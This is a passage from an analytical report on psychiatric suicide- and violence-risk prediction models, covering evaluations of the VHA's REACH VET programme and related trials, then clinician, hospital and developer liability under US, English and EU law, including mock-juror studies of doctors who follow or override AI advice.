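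Most of these alerts were for returning patients. When Kline-Simon and colleagues counted only each patient's first visit, the median number of alerts at the lowest threshold fell from 162 to two a day. A therapist who sees a suicidal man every week might get the same alert every time. If she has already assessed him and made a safety plan, dismissing the fifth alert may be sensible. Hospitals that count dismissed alerts should therefore separate new warnings from repeats, so that they don't mistake ordinary care for neglect.

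Clinicians' values might also justify dismissing some alerts. In Brown's survey, 87% of clinicians thought that missing a high-risk patient was worse than a false alarm, and more than half of those thought it was at least five times worse. If it is five times worse, the threshold rule justifies acting only when the risk is above about 17%, well over Kaiser's 6.4%. But when responding to an alert means only asking a few questions about suicidal thoughts, a risk of 6.4% is ample reason to ask them.

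### REACH VET: fewer recorded attempts, no fewer deaths

REACH VET gives each of 141 VHA facilities its own monthly list of patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk. A coordinator passes the names to clinicians, so the programme does not rely on a clinician noticing an alert during an appointment. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, report that staff tried to contact 86% of listed veterans in December 2018, twice the share in March 2017. The share they reached rose from 32% to 61% over the same period.

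Measuring the effect on patients was difficult because the VHA introduced the programme everywhere, leaving no facilities for comparison. A simple before-and-after study would also mislead, because patients appear on the list when their records look especially bad, and many would improve without help (regression to the mean).

To deal with this, McCarthy's team first compared the six months before each patient entered the top 0.1% with the six months after. They then subtracted the change among patients just below the cut-off, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%, who were not in the programme. Finally, they made the same comparison for patients whom the model would have listed in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and subtracted the result. The table shows the percentage-point changes in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt.

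| Period | Top 0.1% | Just below the cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme, 2014–15 | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the programme, 2017–18 | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Change between the periods | | | −2 |

Documented attempts in the top group fell by seven points even without the programme, so the programme did not cause most of the later ten-point fall. The remaining effect is a fall of two points.

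The usually quoted figure of 5% comes from the same analysis after adjustment for age and sex. It means five percentage points (95% interval 3 to 6), not 5% fewer attempts. The gap between the unadjusted two points and the adjusted five is a reason for caution, because the groups differed only slightly in age and sex, and adjusting for such small differences would not normally more than double a result. The groups' attempt rates were also following slightly different trends before anyone entered the list, although the method assumes the trends were the same. However, staff who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would hide part of the benefit.

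Listed patients also completed slightly more outpatient appointments and had about eight fewer psychiatric admissions per 100 patients over six months. The share with a new safety plan rose by about eight percentage points with the same adjustment.

McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 listed patients (0.28%) died by suicide, compared with 92 of 36,602 similar patients (0.25%) before the programme. They calculated that they would have needed about 430,000 observations to detect a 10% reduction, nearly three times as many as they had.

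*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), a larger analysis with longer follow-up, reached the same result. It examined 266,246 observations, including patients listed up to June 2021, and estimated hazard ratios. A hazard ratio below 1 means fewer deaths than expected from the comparison groups.

| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% interval |
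|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83–1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94–1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68–1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so the programme may have had no effect. It may also have had an effect too small to detect, since detecting a 10% difference over 12 months would take about 1.4 million patients. A large benefit in the first year looks unlikely, because the 12-month interval extends only to a 6% reduction, but the 24-month interval includes reductions of up to 32%.

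Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die. Compared with people who survive an attempt, those who die by suicide tend to be older, are more often men, have more physical illness and use more lethal methods. The fall in attempts may also have been partly an artefact of how staff recorded them.

The older model flagged only 2.2% of the patients who died by suicide, so even a programme that prevented half of the suicides among flagged patients would have reduced suicides among all VHA patients by only about 1%.

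Critics have focused on the model. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* found that it missed 82% of suicides among veterans involved with the criminal legal system, a smaller share than among other veterans. Its researchers accept that the programme has benefits but say the model needs improvement. Meerwijk and colleagues worked on retraining it for veterans with legal involvement. Those in contact with the VHA's justice programmes had an annual suicide rate of about 150 per 100,000, compared with about 40 for other VHA patients. Both evaluations of outcomes cover the older model, so the VHA's revised model may not have the same effects.

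The REACH VET evaluations also do not test whether using a score to select patients works better than letting clinicians select them. They compare having both a list and an outreach programme with having neither, and McCarthy's team could not separate the effects of the two. If clinicians had named the patients who worried them most, and staff had contacted those patients just as persistently, the results might have been as good or better. The programme's experience also does not transfer easily to an emergency department, as opponents of compulsory scores argue in Psychiatric Times. VHA staff can spend weeks trying to reach someone, while the clinician in Case B has to decide what to do with the man that night.

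### Trials that measure patients' outcomes

A small randomised trial in depression did find better outcomes when clinicians could see AI predictions. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States to two groups. One group used software that showed each patient's chance of recovery on eight antidepressants and two combinations, and gave step-by-step advice from a treatment guideline. The other group was trained in the guideline and received the same patient questionnaires, but without the predictions or the automated advice. Clinicians in both groups could prescribe whatever they liked.

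After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients (29%) in the software group no longer had significant depression, compared with none of 19 in the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but would not have been if two of the 19 had recovered. The software's developers ran the trial, which stopped early for lack of money. More of the software group dropped out, with 68% completing 12 weeks compared with 86% of the control group.

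The trial tested the predictions and the guideline advice together, so the benefit may have come from either. Reminders to raise a dose that is not working could help patients even if the predictions were worthless. Benrimoh and colleagues call the result preliminary evidence, which seems right.

Stumbo and colleagues describe a suicide-risk trial in three health systems that comes closer to the question in Case A. Clinics at Kaiser Permanente Northwest, Henry Ford Health and HealthPartners already ask patients about suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire. In ordinary care, a patient who denies such thoughts may get no further assessment. Once a clinic has switched on the model, a patient with a high score who denies suicidal thoughts should get the same full suicide-risk assessment as one who reports them.

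The researchers will count fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. They will also count the patients identified by the questionnaire, by the model, and by both. These counts should show how often the model identifies patients whom ordinary screening would have missed, which the REACH VET evaluations could not show.

The protocol, published in April 2025, contains no results. Stumbo's team expected enrolment to end in July 2025, so the last patients would have completed 180 days of follow-up in early 2026. Because every clinic eventually adopts the model, the analysis has to separate the model's effect from other changes over time. The random timing of adoption helps with this, but it helps less in separating the model's effect from that of training, because each health system trains its clinicians just before the model goes live. If attempts fall, the training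 may be partly responsible.

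## When a clinician is liable for following or overriding a score

A trial such as Stumbo and colleagues' can show whether a model helps patients on average, but after a death a court has to decide whether one clinician took reasonable care of one patient. A claimant can sue her whether she followed the score or overrode it. Madeira and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide whether psychiatrists who departed from an algorithm's recommendation exercised prudent judgement or negligently disregarded an available tool.

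Courts have decided too few negligence cases about medical AI for researchers to study, so *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used an experiment instead. In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service, has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor in a patient's care, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning that cites an opinion article from September 2026. Any account of how a court will treat a psychiatric risk score is therefore a prediction, based mostly on older cases that did not involve software.

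### What a claimant has to prove

The basic elements of negligence are the same in the United States and England:

1. **Duty.** The clinician owed the patient a duty of care. Treating someone is normally enough to create one.
2. **Breach.** The clinician's care fell below the standard of care. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a surgeons' white paper, defines this as the skill and care that a reasonably competent practitioner in the same specialty would provide in similar circumstances.
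3. **Causation.** The breach caused the harm.
4. **Harm.** The patient suffered an injury for which the law allows compensation.

In the United States, a jury usually decides whether a doctor breached the standard of care, after hearing experts from both sides. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes two versions of that standard. Traditionally, jurors compare what the doctor did with what other doctors customarily do. In some states, they now compare it with what a reasonable physician would have done, which can require more than following custom.

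In England, a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury. The usual test comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee (1957), a case about a psychiatric patient who suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way. Since Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), a judge can reject those doctors' opinion if it has no logical basis.

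Causation may be the strongest protection for clinicians who ignore weak alerts. A claimant must ordinarily show that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. Suppose the psychiatrist in Case A carelessly ignores the alert and the woman dies. If the follow-up she should have had prevents only one death in ten, proper care would probably not have saved her, and the claim should fail. Some US states allow compensation for a lost chance of survival, but English courts have refused it in clinical negligence cases. A claimant has a better case when the missing precaution, such as constant observation on a ward, would very probably have worked.

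### Errors of judgement and careless assessments

Courts once tended to treat suicide as the patient's independent act, for which nobody else was liable. They now accept that a clinician's duty can include protecting a patient from foreseeable suicide. *Vox clamantis in deserto* (Scognamiglio, Morena and colleagues, 2023) reports that suicide and attempted suicide are the most common reasons for malpractice claims against psychiatrists in North America, although psychiatry accounts for only about 1% of all paid malpractice claims.

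If a clinician assesses a patient properly and takes reasonable precautions but predicts wrongly, US courts generally treat the mistake as an error of judgement, not negligence. In Bell v New York City Health and Hospitals Corporation (1982), which concerned a patient who tried to kill himself after a hospital released him, a New York appeals court refused to protect decisions made without a careful examination. English judges are warier of the phrase "error of judgement". In Whitehouse v Jordan (1981), the House of Lords held that calling a mistake an error of judgement does not decide whether it was negligent, because some such errors are. The judge has to decide whether a reasonably competent doctor, taking ordinary care, might have made the same mistake.

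A high score makes a later suicide harder to describe as unforeseeable. It also gives the clinician a reason to look further, which affects whether her assessment was adequate. If the psychiatrist in Case A reads the alert, asks about the two emergency visits and the new medication, and still rates the risk low, she has a good defence even if the woman dies. Her defence is much weaker if she gives the same rating after closing the alert unread.

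No court has fixed a probability above which suicide is foreseeable, but one English case suggests what judges may accept. In Rabone v Pennine Care NHS Trust (2012), a hospital had let a voluntary patient go home for two days, and she killed herself. An expert put her risk at 5% on the first day, rising to 20% by the third. The UK Supreme Court held that the risk was "real and immediate" and that the trust had violated her right to life. Judges can therefore find a risk real even when the patient will probably survive. However, this was a human-rights claim about a hospital inpatient, so the figures do not apply directly to an outpatient negligence case. The illustrative risk in Case A, about 1% over 90 days, is also far lower and covers a much longer period.

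### Danger to other people

Someone attacked by a patient has a harder time suing the clinician, because the victim was not the clinician's patient. The leading US case began in 1969, when Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

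In Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California (1976), the California Supreme Court created a duty to protect. If a therapist determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have determined this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, for example by warning them or calling the police. The American Psychiatric Association had argued that therapists cannot predict violence reliably. The majority replied that therapists need only use the ordinary skill of their profession, not predict perfectly.

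Other courts and legislatures have drawn the duty differently:

- California later limited it by statute to cases in which the patient has told the therapist of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.
- The Texas Supreme Court declined to adopt a duty to warn in Thapar v Zezulka (1999).
- Washington's Supreme Court went further than California in Volk v DeMeerleer (2016). There, an outpatient psychiatrist's duty can extend to anyone the patient foreseeably endangers, even if the patient never named a target.
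- In England, the Court of Appeal rejected a claim by the mother of a murdered child in Palmer v Tees Health Authority (1999), because the health authority could not have identified the child as a likely victim.

A violence score is not a threat and does not identify a victim, so a high score alone probably would not create a duty under California's statute. In Washington, a claimant could cite it as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. In any state with a duty to protect, a high score could also help show that a therapist should have taken a patient's actual threat more seriously. A clinician would have good arguments against a rule that a high score alone creates a duty. About a third of people in the VRAG's middle category were violent again over several years. A therapist who warned others about everyone in that category would breach the confidentiality of many patients who were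 never violent again, and in most cases would not know whom to warn.

### Eight combinations of advice and response

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) is the best-known attempt to predict how the law will treat medical AI. It covers the eight possible combinations of three factors: whether the software recommended standard care, whether its advice was right, and whether the doctor followed it.

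| The software's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, and right | No harm, no liability | **Harm and liability** |
| Standard care, but wrong | Harm, no liability | No harm, no liability |
| Nonstandard care, and right | No harm, no liability | Harm, no liability |
| Nonstandard care, but wrong | **Harm and liability** | No harm, no liability |

HealthExec identifies the same two risks for doctors when a patient is harmed: rejecting advice to give standard care, and accepting advice to give nonstandard care. In both cases the doctor has given nonstandard care, so on this view the software's advice doesn't affect liability, and a doctor who always gives standard care is safe. MedTech Dive reports the scholars' worry that doctors will therefore use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, even where it could do better than they can. But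 Price and colleagues also expected the law to change, with courts accepting reliance on AI as a defence for nonstandard care well before holding doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

The matrix is awkward to use in psychiatry for two reasons. A risk score is not a recommendation until a service decides what staff should do about it. A score also can't be right or wrong about one patient in the way a drug dose can, because a 1% estimate may be accurate even if the patient dies. The important question is therefore whether acting on the score is standard care, which varies between services. The VHA requires a clinician to review the record of every veteran on its list, whereas NHS England tells staff not to use risk predictions to decide who gets care.

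Suppose the clinic in Case A requires a full suicide-risk assessment for every patient with a high score, as in Stumbo and colleagues' trial. A claimant could then argue that the assessment is standard care, which would put a psychiatrist who skips it in the upper of the two dangerous cells. If the clinic has no such rule, and patients who deny suicidal thoughts normally keep their routine appointments, acting on the score would mean going beyond standard care, and a psychiatrist who does nothing extra is protected under the matrix. She would still be wise to ask a few more questions, because an extra conversation, unlike an unusual dose of chemotherapy, is very unlikely to injure a patient.

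By contrast, admitting the woman against her will because of her score would be nonstandard care, and she could sue over it. Scognamiglio and colleagues list unnecessary hospitalisation among the grounds for claims against psychiatrists.

In Case B, a careful clinician would fully assess the man, even though his low score seems to support sending him home, because he cannot say what he will do tomorrow and his brother insisted on bringing him in. If she sends him home because of the score and he kills himself, her case falls in the lower dangerous cell, and her defence is poor because the hospital had almost no data on him. If she overrides the score and assesses him, she is giving standard care, and English guidance further strengthens her position because it rules out relying on the score.

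### What mock jurors decide

Tobia and colleagues tested these predictions in March 2020, analysing responses from 1,356 US adults. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor used an AI system to choose a dose of chemotherapy. The system advised either the standard dose or one five times as high, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment always harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability.

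Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 doctors at four German university hospitals. They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give standard care | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
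| Accepted advice to give nonstandard care | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected advice to give nonstandard care | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected advice to give standard care | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints one of the German doctors' ratings as 60.07, but 6.07 fits its other figures.)

Under the matrix, the doctor in the second row should be liable and the doctor in the third row should not. The third doctor gave standard care when the software had recommended nonstandard care, but none of the four groups rated him significantly more reasonable than the second doctor, and the 2020 group of US adults rated him slightly less reasonable. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people judge a doctor both by whether the care was standard and by whether the software recommended it.

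The newer results show the same general pattern among US adults, but the differences are much smaller. The gap between the top and bottom rows fell from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023. Attitudes may have changed, or the two recruitment companies may have reached different kinds of people. In both experiments, the patient always came to harm, so a doctor who rejected the advice always appeared to have rejected good advice. The ratings cannot separate disapproval of doctors who override software from disapproval of those who turn out to have been wrong.

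Experiments in radiology address missed warnings more directly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 participants, some of whom judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. That share fell only to 50% when AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly three-quarters when AI had found it.

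When AI had also missed the bleeding, telling participants how often its negative results were wrong reduced the share siding with the patient over the radiologist from half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, says that people who know AI makes mistakes are also more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

In the second experiment, his team tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. AI had correctly flagged the scan, but the radiologist had seen no bleeding. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* gives the results for 282 participants. When the radiologist had read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when he had also read it beforehand. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading would help when AI misses the problem,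 as in Case B.

None of these experiments concerned psychiatry, where there are reasons to expect different results. Any expert can later check a scan for bleeding, but nobody can re-examine how a patient seemed on the day of an appointment. Jurors may also hold a suicidal patient partly responsible, or feel more sympathy for the family. Psychiatric alerts are also wrong much more often than most people would guess. In the illustrative outpatient clinic, nearly 99% of flagged patients do not attempt suicide in the period. A defence lawyer would tell the jury this, and Bernstein's findings suggest it would help. The patient's lawyer could reply that the flag still meant ten times the average risk.

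The participants also decided alone, after reading a short summary, whereas real jurors hear rival experts and discuss the case. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but Tobia and colleagues point out that likely verdicts still matter because lawyers consider them when they settle.

### A logged score as evidence

Before hospitals had risk models, a claimant had to argue that a psychiatrist should have noticed a danger. An electronic record may now show that the software displayed a warning and that the psychiatrist closed it within seconds. Hospital systems commonly log who opened a record and when, and US claimants can ask a court to order a hospital to hand over such logs. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the radiology experiments, describes the likely result for a doctor who disagrees with AI and is wrong: "this will be used against you" (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical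 workflow lowers medical liability perception*).

Lawyers might find records like those from the Vanderbilt trial, in which clinicians did not choose to assess the patient after 168 of the 289 pop-ups. After another 58, they chose to assess the patient but left no record of doing so. Those 58 cases could be harder to defend, because the clinician had accepted that the patient needed an assessment. With passive alerts, a log can show that the software displayed a warning even if the clinician never saw it.

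A dismissed alert proves at most that the clinician received a warning, not that the warning was a good one or that acting on it would have saved the patient. The defence may use the same logs to show that the model flagged hundreds of patients who came to no harm, or that the clinician had assessed this patient after an identical alert the week before. A low score can also help the defence as evidence that a death was hard to foresee, but it will not help much if the clinician had better evidence, as in Case B.

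*Influencing factors of suicide in hospitalized patients with mental disorders* examined Chinese court documents on inpatient suicides and found a suicide risk assessment in only 75 cases (28%). It warns that a hospital may be liable if staff rate a patient as high risk but don't take strict precautions, and that leaving out the assessment can also affect liability. Chinese law differs from US and English law, but a US lawyer could make both arguments about a computed score.

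### How the standard of care may change

For now, a psychiatrist whose hospital has no risk model is unlikely to be negligent for working without one. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that failing to use medical AI is not yet negligent because its use is not yet customary. This could change as more hospitals adopt risk models and experts begin to testify that competent psychiatrists consult them. Tobia and colleagues expect that any legal incentive to accept AI advice will strengthen as medical AI becomes more common.

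A US court can also hold clinicians liable who followed their profession's usual practice. In Helling v Carey (1974), Washington's Supreme Court held two eye doctors liable for not testing a woman under 40 for glaucoma, although the profession did not routinely test people her age and only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. The court reasoned that the test was simple, cheap and safe, and that blindness was a grave harm. A claimant could argue much the same for computing a suicide risk score and asking a few questions when it is high. The comparison is imperfect, because doctors can confirm and treat glaucoma far more reliably than they can predict and prevent a suicide attempt. Helling was also controversial, and few courts have followed it.

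English law would probably change more slowly. Under the Bolam test, a psychiatrist who distrusts risk scores needs only a responsible body of colleagues who share her view, and she would easily find one because NHS England's guidance supports it. In the United States, some participants in the Psychiatric Times debate want accreditation rules to require scores in emergency departments. Such rules would give claimants a strong argument that using scores is standard care.

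Madeira and colleagues argue that a clinician can override a tool that complies with every regulation and still meet the standard of care, if the tool's output does not fit the patient, the setting or the threat to the patient's liberty. A hospital or developer may also share liability for a bad tool. That could reduce the damages the clinician has to pay, but she would still have to use her own judgement.

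### What psychiatrists fear

The doctors whom Stroud and colleagues interviewed in 2022 worried about liability both for following a score and for overriding one. One psychiatrist believed that a doctor who trusted the machine would be at fault if the patient died. A family doctor wondered whether a flag would make him liable in a situation close to Case A, in which software flags a patient, the doctor talks to him and senses no immediate danger, and the patient then kills himself. Another psychiatrist asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" The interviewees disagreed about whether the doctor, the hospital or the developer would be responsible. The interviews record the concerns of 42 doctors in one health system and don't measure how likely those outcomes are. Research on the subject is sparse. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review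 of doctors' views, found only three studies that explored malpractice and four that explored liability.

Fear of being sued can change treatment even when a lawsuit is unlikely. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests, admit patients or avoid difficult cases mainly to protect themselves. Scognamiglio and colleagues surveyed 254 Italian psychiatrists online in 2023, and 153 (60%) said they practised defensively with at least half of their patients. 138 (54%) said they advised hospital admission for at least half of the suicidal patients whose mental state did not justify it. Only 50 (20%) had ever received a complaint. Psychiatrists who felt in more legal danger were more likely to practise defensively, as were younger psychiatrists, but having faced legal action was not associated with defensive practice.

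Italian psychiatrists have more reason than most to worry about the law. A rule called the position of guarantee obliges them to prevent patients from harming themselves or others, and Italian courts have frequently convicted psychiatrists because of what their patients did. The survey also recruited through hospital departments and social media, so those most worried about the law may have been the most likely to reply. It relied on self-reports and included no questions about AI. Madeira and colleagues cite it as evidence that legal pressure affects clinical decisions before anyone sues, but they accept that it does not establish a pattern for Europe.

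If defensive psychiatrists elsewhere behave in the same way, they will follow high scores and override low ones. A high score gives them another reason to admit a patient, because they fear a lawyer would cite it if the patient died. They find little reassurance in a low score, because they would still have to explain why they relied on it. Admissions would therefore rise however accurate the model was. Researchers could test this by comparing admissions before and after a hospital introduces a score, separately for patients with high and low scores.

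## What hospitals, developers and regulators answer for

A psychiatrist may share the blame for a patient's death with the company that designed the model, the hospital that bought it and decided who would see the scores, and the regulator, whether or not it examined the model. Psychiatrists who fear being sued usually assume that the blame will fall on them, but how far these organisations share it depends on laws that differ between countries and are changing quickly in Europe.

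### The clinician as a liability sink

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat out of a machine, because she absorbs legal liability for errors she has little control over. Usually, the software makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts it or substitutes her own decision. She answers for the outcome either way, though she may not know what data the developer used or that the software is less accurate for some ethnic groups.

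They compare the psychiatrist's position to that of a driver in a self-driving car. In many Tesla collisions, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before the first impact. No driver could have reacted in time, but in a country such as the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault, the driver would probably still be liable. A psychiatrist has more time to respond, so the comparison holds better for control over the system than for time.

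Lawton and colleagues add that a clinician who decides before checking the software avoids the problem only when it agrees with her. Legally, this is slightly too pessimistic, because mock jurors in Bernstein's study were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's result.

Claimants have practical reasons to sue the clinician rather than the software company. To win against the company, they must prove a defect in an opaque system, which requires expensive experts. A claim against a clinician needs less evidence, and the clinician's employer can usually pay. Fotheringham and Smith, in *Accidental injustice*, also expect courts in England and Wales to hold clinicians solely negligent for harm that began with a software defect.

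Clinicians in one US study of suicide-risk models, *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, wanted to know where their personal liability ended. One worried about an alert arriving while they were off sick. Another thought the liability would be smaller if the whole care team could see the score. The hospital, not the clinician, decides who receives alerts and who covers absences.

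The main counterargument is that only the clinician sees the patient. Nobody at a software company could know that the man in Case B gave short, flat answers or that his brother had insisted on bringing him in. If the law excused a clinician whenever certified software had rated a patient low risk, she would have less reason to observe the patient closely herself. Making her responsible also gives the family an identifiable person to hold to account. Bottomley and Thaldar (2023), in *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*, describe a similar proposal that treats software like a medical student, whose mistakes are the supervising doctor's responsibility. But a doctor can learn a student's weaknesses by questioning him, while she can learn a model's only if the developer or the hospital tells her.

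The counterargument justifies holding the clinician responsible for what she could have noticed, but not for what only the developer knew. In Case B she can see how the man behaves, but she may not realise that his low score comes from a nearly empty record unless the software warns her. Madeira and colleagues think software should give a warning when its data are a poor match for the patient. If the developer left out that warning, the design contributed to the mistake.

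Lawton and colleagues would also change what the software displays. Instead of recommending a treatment, it could predict the results of each option, and the clinician and patient could then decide together. They think clinicians would accept liability more readily for decisions they understood and controlled. A suicide-risk score falls short of this because it gives one probability, without estimating how admission or a return home would change it. (Lawton runs clinical AI at an English hospital trust, and his declaration of interests describes him as "a potential liability sink".)

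### Who would pay after a wrongly low score

Suppose a company's model gives a low risk score to patients with empty records. The company knows that the model is unreliable for new patients but doesn't say so. A hospital buys it, never tests it on new patients, and tells staff to use it for triage. A clinician less observant than the one in Case B accepts the low score and sends the man home, and he kills himself that night.

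Madeira and colleagues compare four ways of allocating liability, adapted from Bottomley and Thaldar. The table applies each to this death.

| Liability model | Who would pay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliance:** the law wholly or partly protects a clinician who reasonably relied on a certified tool | The hospital or the company, if the family can prove a case against either | Encourages clinicians to follow scores, and may leave the family with nothing |
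| **Deviance:** the clinician is fully responsible because AI is only a tool | The clinician, or her employer or insurer | Lets the company and the hospital avoid the cost of their own failures |
| **No-fault:** a fund or insurance scheme compensates without anyone proving blame | The fund | Weakens the incentive to prevent the next death |
| **Layered accountability:** each party answers for what it controlled | The company, the hospital and the clinician, in shares | Requires a court to untangle three sets of failures |

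The reliance model might not excuse this clinician, because a reasonable clinician would have noticed the man's answers. It would give more protection to a clinician whose patient seemed well. The family would then depend on its claims against the company and the hospital, which would hold most of the evidence.

Under the deviance model, the family has a clear defendant, but the company has little financial reason to correct the tool, so the next hospital to buy it could repeat the mistake. Clinicians would also have more reason to practise defensively, particularly if their hospital required them to use a tool they could not examine.

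A no-fault fund would spare the family from proving negligence, but it would need a rule for which deaths qualify. The National Confidential Inquiry counted about 1,700 suicides a year among mental-health patients in the UK and Jersey. If software had rated half of those patients low risk, a fund covering every such death would receive about 850 claims a year, many for deaths that no existing tool or clinician would have foreseen. Bottomley and Thaldar mention a scheme in New Zealand that limits certain medical claims to unusual injuries. A suicide fund could similarly require evidence that the software had malfunctioned, but the family would then again have to prove something close to a defect.

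Madeira and colleagues prefer layered accountability. Developers would answer for design, validation and misleading claims, and hospitals for buying, testing and monitoring the tool and for training staff. Clinicians would answer for interpreting the result for a particular patient. Madeira and colleagues present this as a proposal, not as existing European law.

The rule for collecting damages can matter as much as each party's share of liability. Suppose a court awards the family €400,000 and finds the company 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the clinician 20%. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect all of it from the hospital, which then tries to recover €200,000 from the company. Under proportional liability, each party owes only its own share. If the company is bankrupt, the hospital loses the €200,000 under the first rule and the family loses it under the second.

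Bottomley and Thaldar favour replacing lawsuits, at least while the technology is new, with a special body that investigates, reconciles the parties, pays compensation and writes guidance. Its investigators could discover that a model fails for new patients and tell every hospital that uses it, whereas a confidential settlement might keep the problem secret. However, scholars have scrutinised this idea much less than the liability models.

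### English hospitals and their suppliers

English law already gives hospitals a large share of the financial risk. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, published a statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. On clinical negligence, Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that an NHS trust using AI diagnostic tools keeps a non-delegable duty of care to its patients, so it can't avoid responsibility by entrusting the work to someone else. The trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It must choose suitable tools and train its staff, and it is liable for its employees' negligence. Mills & Reeve say the Taskforce's statement is not legally binding, though they expect it to influence judges.

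For an employed NHS clinician, the liability sink therefore mostly means taking the blame, since the trust pays the damages. But as Lawton and colleagues note, the trust is liable for an employee's negligence only if the employee is found to be at fault. A claim that the trust itself failed to train staff or test a model doesn't require that finding, but is harder to prove.

The trust can try to recover its money from the developer, but much depends on the contract they negotiated beforehand. The contract may contain an indemnity, a promise to cover such losses. Without one, the trust can ask a court for a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but it must show that the developer was also liable to the patient, and the contract may exclude such claims.

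The family may get nothing if the clinician relied on the tool reasonably and the tool was wrong. A non-delegable duty doesn't necessarily help, because it ordinarily requires only that people take reasonable care, not that nothing goes wrong. In a product liability claim, the family would not have to prove carelessness, but the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not clearly cover software supplied on its own. A scanner with built-in AI may count as a product, while a suicide-risk model inside a record system probably does not. Marks & Clerk reports that Medical Protection, which indemnifies doctors, has drawn attention to this gap.

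On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission proposed closing the gap by treating software and AI as products. The law has not yet changed. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) says the consultation runs until 14 January 2027 and a final report should follow in late 2027. An article in Counsel, a magazine for barristers, raises the possibility of making healthcare providers strictly liable for harm from medical AI. Providers already bear much of the financial risk of their employees' mistakes. Strict liability would protect the family in the example above, but it could discourage trusts from adopting a useful model.

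### European safety rules

The European Union regulates AI mainly through safety rules that apply before anyone comes to harm. The AI Act classifies much medical software as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data and keep technical records. They must also design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and reject its output.

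The Act also gives duties to deployers, the hospitals or services that use a system. They must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to people with enough training and authority, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Hospitals do not have to comply with the high-risk rules yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in listed sensitive uses, including triage of emergency patients, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Software intended to predict a psychiatric relapse can already be a medical device under separate European rules, and its maker then has to evaluate it clinically and monitor it after sale.

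The AI Act does not provide compensation for patients. *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* explains that patients would have had to seek it under two directives proposed in 2022, one on liability for defective products and one on liability for fault. Only the first became law.

The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped claimants who had to prove carelessness. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a defendant had breached a relevant duty, and the breach had probably influenced the system's output, the court could have presumed that the breach caused that output. *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) reports that the European Commission found no prospect of agreement and formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

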